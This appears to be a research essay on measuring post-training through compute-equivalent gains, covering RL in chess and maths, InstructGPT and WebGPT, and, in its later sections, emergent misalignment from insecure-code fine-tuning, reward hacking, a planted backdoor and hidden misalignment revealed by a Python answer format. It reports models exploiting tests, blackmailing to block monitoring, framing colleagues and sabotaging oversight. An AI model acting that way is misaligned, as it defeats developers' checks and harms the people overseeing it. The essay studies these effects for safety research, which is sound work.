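All the scores so far are for a single attempt (pass@1). Shen and colleagues also measured pass@16, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. RL raised pass@1 at every model size, but it clearly raised pass@16 only in the smallest model. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and using the same compute for more pretraining could raise it more than RL did.

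An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving any given puzzle on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@16 is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

After RL, the model always solves 80% of the puzzles and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 80%, while its pass@16 has fallen from 81% to 80%.

One RL run can therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain on pass@1 and a gain of about 1 on pass@16. If RL lowers pass@16, the gain on that metric is below 1. Pass@1 is the better guide for someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt, while pass@16 is more relevant if a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

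The difference is central to a dispute about whether RL gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after RL on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems with one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the RL models used, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

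Others disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues that RL can extend reasoning beyond the base model's capacity when the training problems follow a curriculum, or planned order. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues found sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

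In chess, researchers can calculate the probability that a model gives to every legal move. If RL only sharpened the model's existing probabilities, the new ones would be the old ones raised to some power above 1 and rescaled to add up to 1. Shen and colleagues tested this on a 50-million-parameter model. After 750 steps of RL, the best single power was 1.35, which indicates some sharpening on average, but it accounted for only 17% of the change in the probabilities. Fitting a separate power for each position accounted for a median of 49% of the change, with wide variation.

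They then sorted the changes by type. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose. In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and RL eventually made the right move the most likely, though another wrong move kept a substantial share.

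These findings do not refute Yue and colleagues, because the earlier model could still make a move to which it gives a low probability. A move with a 4% chance per attempt would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But a puzzle that requires three such moves in a row would take more than 15,000 attempts on average. In practice, only the trained model can solve that puzzle, but whether RL "adds" the ability depends on whether a solution that rare counts as something the earlier model could already do.

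The chess data also show that a compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of how much post-training changes a model. During RL, the entropy of the same 50-million-parameter model's move choices, a measure of how widely it spreads probability across moves, fell by about half. A flat pass@16 in the larger models is therefore no evidence that RL left their play unchanged. Fine-tuning had changed the smaller model's preferences even more than RL did. Its preferences before fine-tuning explained 40% of the variation in its preferences afterwards, while its fine-tuned preferences explained 56% of the variation after 750 steps of RL. Some of the change from fine-tuning may come simply from letting the model write out its reasoning.

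### A replication in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model. They pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each one on worked solutions and trained it with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Again, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and RL raised the score faster in versions with more pretraining.

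This makes it less likely that the interaction is specific to chess. But the replication used only one model size, so it doesn't show how the slope depends on the number of parameters. It also measured only pass@1, so it doesn't show whether pass@16 stays flat in mathematics.

Shen and colleagues warn against using their constants to predict how language models will behave. Their chess vocabulary has 81 tokens, every answer is exactly right or wrong, and solving a puzzle requires no knowledge of the world. Many language model tasks have several acceptable answers, and a reward for them is harder to define. The largest models in the RL experiments were also tiny by current standards. The researchers omitted an adjustment that helps models handle longer texts than they saw in pretraining. Including it improved the fine-tuned models, especially the smaller ones, so the measured effect of model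 size may be slightly off.

### Pretraining loss as a yardstick for frontier models

In the chess experiment, pretraining loss predicted the final score well because the models used the same set of tokens, test games and RL method, and were compared at equal RL compute. Any of these conditions may fail when comparing the leading commercial models, but a proposal for regulating their development now centres on loss.

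In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. He argued that most other methods only make use of the intelligence that a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

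Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes them with figures.

Kaplan first objects that loss reflects none of what a model gains from RL. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison with o3, which scores 149, and attributes much of the improvement to RL. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss could stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

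These scores also allow a rough estimate of a compute-equivalent gain. GPT-4.5 is 10 points above GPT-4o, and o3 is 22 points above it. If GPT-4.5's advantage came entirely from extra pretraining compute, and the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that compute, then

CEG of o3 over GPT-4o = (compute of GPT-4.5 / compute of GPT-4o)^2.2

OpenAI has not published the ratio. If it were 5, the gain would be about 34, and if it were 10, the gain would be about 160. Both gains are well above the central estimate of 10 for early reasoning models. These estimates depend heavily on one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 may also have differed from GPT-4o in its algorithms and data.

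The chess results both support and weaken Kaplan's objection. Under the joint law, two models with the same loss can have very different scores if one has had more RL, which matches the comparison between GPT-4o and o1. But models with worse pretraining also improve more slowly with RL and, among the smallest models, reach a lower ceiling. A limit on loss might therefore also reduce what RL can add, though how much is unclear. Open-weight models kept improving at equal perplexity, and Ivanov concludes that if the same holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

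Second, companies could easily manipulate the measure. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the reported loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Even figures reported honestly are hard to compare, because loss depends on the training data and on how a developer divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz points out in the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He adds that OpenAI's own graph may not correct for a change of tokens with GPT-4o. The differences being measured are also small, since the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models has fallen by only about 0.156 a year even since the acceleration in early 2026, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham.

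Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, each a set of tasks with a way of awarding rewards, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan therefore wants developers to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as loss.

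## InstructGPT and gains in preference and truthfulness

Scores in mathematics, programming and chess measure what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey also contains two estimates based on scores that partly measure what a model tends to do. These are for InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, and WebGPT, which it fine-tuned to answer questions using a web browser. Their compute-equivalent gains, over 3,900 and over 220 respectively, are among the largest in the survey.

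### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a request by adding to it. In an example OpenAI picked to illustrate this, a researcher asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to do what users ask.

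The InstructGPT researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate good responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings. They then used RL to make the model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

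Davidson and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took 0.14% as much compute as pretraining and RLHF 0.17%, or about 0.3% together. OpenAI's own figures are 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for RLHF, compared with 3,640 for pretraining, which gives a higher total of 1.8%. (A petaflop/s-day is the computation done in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Most of the difference probably comes from the pretraining examples that Ouyang and colleagues mixed into RLHF to preserve the model's other skills, eight for every response the model generated. If these examples were as long as Davidson and colleagues assumed the responses to be, they added 8 × 0.17%, or about 1.4%.

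### The figure of over 3,900

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. The largest GPT-3 had about 130 times the compute of the smallest InstructGPT, so this comparison gives a gain of over 130. Davidson and colleagues went further by multiplying two gains. Supervised fine-tuning improved on GPT-3 with a good prompt by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase did:

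30 × 130 = 3,900

A footnote to the same passage multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520. The 30 is roughly 175/6 and the 4 is roughly 6/1.3, so the two versions probably compare different pairs of models. Both products rely on the assumption that the improvements add up linearly. The higher one also implies a comparison with a base model of 5 trillion parameters, which nobody had trained and which would be almost 30 times the size of the largest GPT-3.

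Davidson and colleagues call the preference score overly optimistic because RLHF optimised for exactly that. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who had, so InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of particular raters. But unlike GPT-3, it had still been trained to produce outputs that people prefer.

The scaling curve is a bigger problem. Adding a short prefix to the prompt also improved GPT-3's responses by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. The prefix came from a competition in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones. An hour of work on a prompt probably did not give GPT-3 as much ability as 130 times the pretraining. More likely, GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks, and a larger model was hardly more inclined to carry out requests. The slope b in the formula CEG = 10^((p* − p) / b) is then close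 to zero, which inflates the gain. If Davidson and colleagues had included the prefix in their product, the gain would have been over 500,000.

On many tests of capability, InstructGPT gained nothing. The smallest model's accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, went from 54.9% to 55.2%. On DROP, a reading test, the largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 15.2 when the prompt contained no solved examples. That is below the 17.7 of the smallest GPT-3, so the gain is less than 1/130. (DROP measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so part of the drop may be a matter of style.)

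The preference score also covers only some dispositions. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 when it had to rely on a given text, but it gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. RLHF made the model more compliant, which improved its behavior only in some cases.

Using 3,900 in the human-prior argument would suggest that InstructGPT kept far less of its human prior than a reasoning model with a gain of 10. In compute-equivalents, InstructGPT's post-training would have added 3,899 times as much as its pretraining supplied, compared with nine times for the reasoning model. That would be a strange conclusion, because InstructGPT's fine-tuning consisted of training it to imitate people, produce answers they liked and predict more human text.

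### TruthfulQA and WebGPT

Besides its gain in preference, Davidson and colleagues give InstructGPT a compute-equivalent gain of over 130 on three benchmarks. One is TruthfulQA, and the other two test summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues list identical scores on the two summary benchmarks for all twelve models they tested, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

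Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. They expected models to repeat such errors because the errors are common in human text. A larger model learns its training text better, so it should repeat them more often. The results agreed:

| GPT-3 model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
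| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models get some credit for saying little, because "No comment" counts as true. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed between 1.3 and 175 billion parameters.

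The test is somewhat unfair to the largest model, because Lin and colleagues discarded questions that it consistently answered correctly. On the 380 questions they did not filter, the average truth score fell from 0.38 to 0.26 as model size increased, then rose to 0.28 for the largest model. Another family, GPT-Neo/J, also became less truthful with size, even though they had not filtered any questions against it. Larger models did better when the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so they had more factual knowledge even though they repeated more misconceptions.

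WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based browser. They also trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it to choose the answer with the highest predicted rating from several that WebGPT wrote. The largest WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. The smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. The largest GPT-3 used about 220 times as much training compute as the smallest WebGPT, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain at over 220.

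The improvement is large, although some of it comes from access to the web rather than a change in disposition. The figure of 220 is a poor measure of the improvement. In Lin and colleagues' data, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 is more truthful than the 175-billion-parameter one, so a method that left the smaller model unchanged would have a compute-equivalent gain of over 500.

### One fine-tuned model, four answers

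Ouyang and colleagues' TruthfulQA results allow several gains to be calculated for the same model. Their prompts included a plain one with a few sample questions and answers, and a cautious one with an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The last column compares the smallest InstructGPT with the GPT-3 curve, which is interpolated between model sizes on a logarithmic scale or extended where necessary.

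| Measure | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain prompt | 31.2% | 22.0% | 28.4% | 29.7% | 1.3 or about 270 |
| True, cautious prompt | 34.0% | 41.4% | 57.0% | 35.5% | 1.4 |
| True and informative, plain prompt | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% | 28.5% | about 800 or 2,400 |
| True and informative, cautious prompt | 21.2% | 21.2% | 22.6% | 33.9% | about 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁹ |

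In the first row, both possible gains are above 1 even though fine-tuning made the 1.3-billion-parameter model slightly less truthful. GPT-3's score falls and then rises as model size increases, so it matches the fine-tuned model's 29.7% once on the way down and, if the rise continues, again at about twice the size of the largest model. In the last two rows, the lower value comes from extending the line through the two largest GPT-3 models, and the higher value comes from extending the line through the smallest and the largest.

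With 817 questions, each score has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points, so 29.7% is not clearly different from 31.2% or 28.4%. The calculated gain still does not measure how far fine-tuning changed the model, because it ranges from 1.4 to 10¹⁹ depending on the prompt and the grading rule.

### Three ways the formula fails

To see how each of these problems arises, suppose a base model pretrained with 10²³ FLOP admits its mistakes in 40% of test cases, and fine-tuning raises this to 55%.

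When the base models' curve is nearly flat, a small change in its estimated slope greatly changes the compute-equivalent gain. If base models gain half a point with every tenfold increase in compute, a 15-point improvement is a gain of 10^(15/0.5), or 10³⁰. If the slope is a quarter of a point, the gain is 10⁶⁰, and if the slope is zero, the gain is undefined. A test with 1,000 cases has a sampling error of about 1.5 points per score, which is too large to distinguish these slopes. GPT-3's toxicity barely changes with model size. With no special instruction, its average toxicity score was 0.228 at the smallest of the three sizes and 0.231 at the largest.

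If base models instead lost 5 points with every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the formula would give a 15-point improvement a gain of 10^(15/−5), or 0.001, which is equivalent to a thousandfold loss of compute. Fine-tuning that lowered the score from 40% to 25% would have a gain of 1,000, even though it made the behaviour worse. No increase in pretraining compute can match the improvement, because every increase lowers the score.

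**A curve that turns back.** Suppose that the base models follow a U-shaped curve:

score = 35 + 5 × (log₁₀ C − 24)²

This gives 40% at 10²³ FLOP, as before. The curve reaches 55% at both 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gain is either 0.1 or 1,000. It also returns to 40% at 10²⁵ FLOP, so a method with no effect has a gain of either 1 or 100.

Curves of this shape are common enough to matter. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of eleven winning tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. A single solved example in the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on all eleven. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports the opposite pattern on a test of prompt injection, in which a model should not obey instructions hidden in its input. Performance first improved with size and then got worse.

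Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, found many such turns in truthfulness among 63 base models from 16 families. In 14 families with standard training, TruthfulQA scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose among small models, but the two rose together among larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in Meta's OPT family to 7 billion in the Falcon family. The exact positions are doubtful because Falcon had only three models and the confidence interval for Pythia's turning point extends to 13.4 billion parameters, beyond the size of its largest model.

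Whether truthfulness rises or falls with capability also depends on the training data. In families trained on carefully selected text, such as Phi, Amin found that truthfulness rose with HellaSwag scores at every size tested. A developer could therefore calculate a finite compute-equivalent gain for one family and no finite gain for another, even if the same fine-tuning had the same effect on both.

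### Dispositions that improve with scale

The formula can work for dispositions as well as capabilities if base models' scores improve steadily with compute, and by clearly more than the measurement error. The fine-tuned model's score should also fall within the range of the base models' scores, and every model should get the same prompt.

Truthfulness in newer models may qualify. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preregistered study, Canale (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The share of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, or about 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. If compute grew in proportion to size, fine-tuning that cut false answers by 10 points would have a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(10/19), or 3.4. That is a reasonable number, and a small error in the slope would not change it much.

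However, the test offered two answers to each question, so 53% is about what a model would get by guessing. The larger models may simply have known more. In the same study, the share of risky answers to questions about the model's own dispositions varied too little across model sizes for a useful calculation, staying between 37% and 48%.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates knowledge from honesty by asking for a model's belief and then checking whether the model contradicts it under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between compute and honesty. The models include finished assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results don't show the effect of scale on base models alone, and differences in post-training may explain part of the correlation. Still, the results don't support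 the idea that honesty improves with scale as knowledge does.

Many other safety scores do rise with compute. *Safetywashing* (2024) found this for a range of benchmarks and warns that such scores may mostly reflect general capability. If so, the formula would work for them because they measure a capability. A rising score doesn't always mean this, since a model could become both more capable and more inclined to behave well as it grows. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is a plausible example. Canale lists it among the properties that improve with scale, but also cites studies in which larger models flatter users more.

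Within a single model family, a larger model can also behave better on one measure and worse on another, so no single exchange rate between pretraining and "better behaviour" could describe both changes. In one study that Canale cites, the share of sycophantic answers about images rose from 72.4% for the Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters to 95.3% for the one with 72 billion, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

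Canale proposes measuring the effort needed to correct a behaviour instead. For each risk, the "alignment burden" is the amount of training that brings a model of size N to a fixed safety target:

burden = a × N^α

Unlike the compute-equivalent gain, this measure is defined even when no base model reaches the target by itself. For risky dispositions, α was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times as much corrective compute. For false answers, α was −0.05, so the corrective compute hardly changed with model size. Both exponents are averages over the full range of model sizes, and the local slopes rose towards 1 among the larger models.

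The burden still depends on knowing what to correct. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Training that used the trigger removed the behaviour within 128 to 256 examples, but safety training without knowledge of the trigger left it in place at four of the five model sizes.

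## Insecure code and reward hacking

A few thousand training examples can change how a language model behaves on almost any subject while adding little to its skills. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave hostile and dishonest answers to ordinary questions after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises also misbehaved elsewhere, but much less if its training prompt had presented the cheating as acceptable. In both experiments, models that learned nearly the same behaviour in training ended up with very different dispositions.

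### Six thousand insecure programs

The insecure-code dataset contains about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming. In each, the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user did not ask for and the assistant does not mention. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples, then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. The model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of misaligned answers as 20%. The share rose to 65% when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble a coding task.

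Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One was trained on secure code written for the same requests, and the other on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second control was trained on the same code as the misaligned model, the difference between them must come from the requests. The researchers suggested that an assistant that provides flawed code on request need not have bad intentions, while one that inserts it without being asked probably does.

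Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception. When they wrapped the test questions in a message about preparing teaching materials, a GPT-4.1 model trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The figure was 0.3% for GPT-4o, and the GPT-4.1 model trained on secure code stayed near zero.

The misaligned GPT-4o also did worse on TruthfulQA, scoring 47.4% on multiple-choice questions. That test mixes knowledge with honesty, so the result does not show how much the model still knew. But emergent misalignment does not require a general breakdown. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) cites experiments in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

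An experiment with recipes shows more clearly that a model's disposition can change while its test score stays the same. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the trip was a road trip. Measured on TruthfulQA, this fine-tuning would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1.

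### The compute needed

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to compare this fine-tuning with GPT-4o's pretraining, so an estimate has to rest on assumptions:

- An average example has 500 tokens.
- The model sees each example once, as in Dubiński and colleagues' own runs on this dataset.
- GPT-4o's pretraining used 10 trillion tokens.
- A token costs the same amount of compute in both stages.

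The number of parameters then cancels out, and the fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute is

(6,000 × 500) / 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁻⁷

or 0.00003%. If examples averaged 2,000 tokens and pretraining used only 2 trillion, the share would be 0.0006%. Even that is 500 times smaller than the lower estimate of 0.3% for InstructGPT's post-training. If OpenAI's fine-tuning service updates only a small set of added weights, the compute per token falls by up to a third, which hardly matters here.

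Fine-tuning on insecure code altered the human prior, even though the amount of compute used suggested it would not. A compute-equivalent gain would not have predicted this any better, since the training was not meant to improve any skill. Fine-tuning on secure code, the control, used about the same amount of compute and had no such effect, so the content of the examples mattered far more than their number.

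### How general and how lasting the effect is

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI obtained the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each field. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct answers in the same fields did not cause misalignment, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites this as evidence that the misalignment does not come from extra fine-tuning alone. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as strongly, so the bad advice did more than undo OpenAI's safety training.

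*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models mastered the training task before they became misaligned, so skill and disposition changed at different times. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

Misaligned models can also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the original number, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Using correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. This suggests the change was shallow, but recovery was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely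 to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Some of the misalignment may also be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues retrained insecure-code models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When it had to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. The gap was much wider when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on plain questions but reached 25% with the Python format. An evaluator who did not know about the insecure code would have little reason to try that format.

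A single misalignment rate doesn't show how a model misbehaves, even when the evaluator asks the right questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

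Insecure code is an artificial case because no developer would choose to train a model on it, but reward hacking can happen in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests report success when the program does not work.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in programming environments that the company had used to train its own models. They gave a model information about some exploits, through its prompt or additional training documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Once the model had learned to exploit the tests, it also misbehaved in unrelated situations. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people and tried to subvert oversight.

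MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to exploit the tests, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75 to 90% lower. The evaluations did not include this prompt, so the model was not just following an instruction in its context. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train Claude.

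The two models had the same pretraining and the same kind of reinforcement learning, and both learned to pass tests by cheating, so their compute-equivalent gains on the training tasks should be similar. But one model was more likely to sabotage safety research, mostly because of a few sentences in the prompt, and comparing the gains would not show which one.

Ordinary safety training was less effective. After the model had learned to exploit the tests, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained it to behave well in conversations. Its misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

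### Replications with open models

Jose and Stastny reproduced the prompt comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass only by exploiting the tests, and after 24 steps of reinforcement learning it did so almost every time. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from this pass rate would be large, although the model had not become a better programmer.

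The models learned to cheat whether or not they were trained with the inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny then tested them in simulated conversations and in two scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. The models trained without the prompt became more misaligned, while those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Extra training documents with a similar message did not prevent the misalignment.

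A replication by the UK AI Security Institute had less clear results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) covers four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models regularly learned to exploit the tests, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. Rates were highest in the scenario about framing a colleague. One model misbehaved in 27% of cases there, but its average across all tests was 6.4%. Inoculation prompts had no clear benefit, and the most misaligned results on two tests came from models that had received one.

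That result is weak evidence against inoculation. Golechha and colleagues tested the prompts on their smallest model, using a penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour. They later found signs that misalignment was more common without the penalty, so there may have been little misalignment for the prompts to prevent. Their models may also have had little tendency to generalise from bad behaviour. When they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the insecure-code dataset, its misalignment rose by only about 4%.

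Wang and colleagues studied an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, which looks for malicious or illegal suggestions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The amount of reward hacking therefore does not predict the change in disposition either. Results depend on the model, its earlier training and the choice of test.

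Even when inoculation works, it may only confine the problem to certain contexts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling a model during fine-tuning that it was a malicious, evil assistant reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as truth-seeking or honest. The original GPT-4.1 did not do this when given the same prompts. The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers or from written reasoning, as in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, which may partly explain why inoculation worked so well there.

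### Characters learned in pretraining

A defender of the human-prior argument can reply that none of this training created a new disposition. A model that has read millions of stories can already imitate villains, and a little fine-tuning may be enough to make it play one. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues explains both experiments this way. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that request. Someone who hides flaws in other people's code is more likely to be malicious, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a security class is just being helpful. The inoculation prompt works similarly, because cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character.

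In a strict version of this view, fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating:

odds after training = odds before training × rⁿ

Here n is the number of examples, and r is how many times more likely a malicious character is than a well-meaning one to give each answer. Suppose the odds of a malicious Assistant start at 1 to 10,000 and r is only 1.01. After 1,000 examples, the odds are about 2 to 1. If the user asks for the insecure code, both characters would write it, so r is 1 and the odds don't change. On this account, a tiny amount of compute can have a large effect because the training only has to shift the odds between characters that pretraining already built.

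Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong, and the quick recovery of misaligned models supports their view. If the order of the examples did not matter, 120 good examples could cancel 6,000 bad ones only if each good example carried 50 times as much evidence as a bad one. More likely, recent examples count for more, or the model had stopped changing long before the last bad example.

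The best evidence that the characters come from pretraining is in the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into recognisable features, on GPT-4o's activity while it processed pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

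Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. Some of its written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona". The researchers suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example.

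Critics object that the persona selection model explains results only after the fact. One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues argued that the opposite result would have fitted the model just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the dataset look deliberate, because the assistant inserts them for no apparent reason. The commenter countered that many developers write such code every day, but conceded that another experiment was harder to dismiss. In that experiment, a model trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if it were living in the nineteenth century, even saying that the United States had 38 states.

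*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two other explanations that do not involve characters. Minegishi and colleagues propose that training one feature also strengthens others that lie close to it inside the model. Wyse and colleagues propose that fine-tuning makes the model follow instructions more readily and see hostile intent in the prompt. Only the first explanation gives pretraining a large role, because features end up close together when the ideas they represent often occur together in the pretraining text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, in addition to changing which one it plays.

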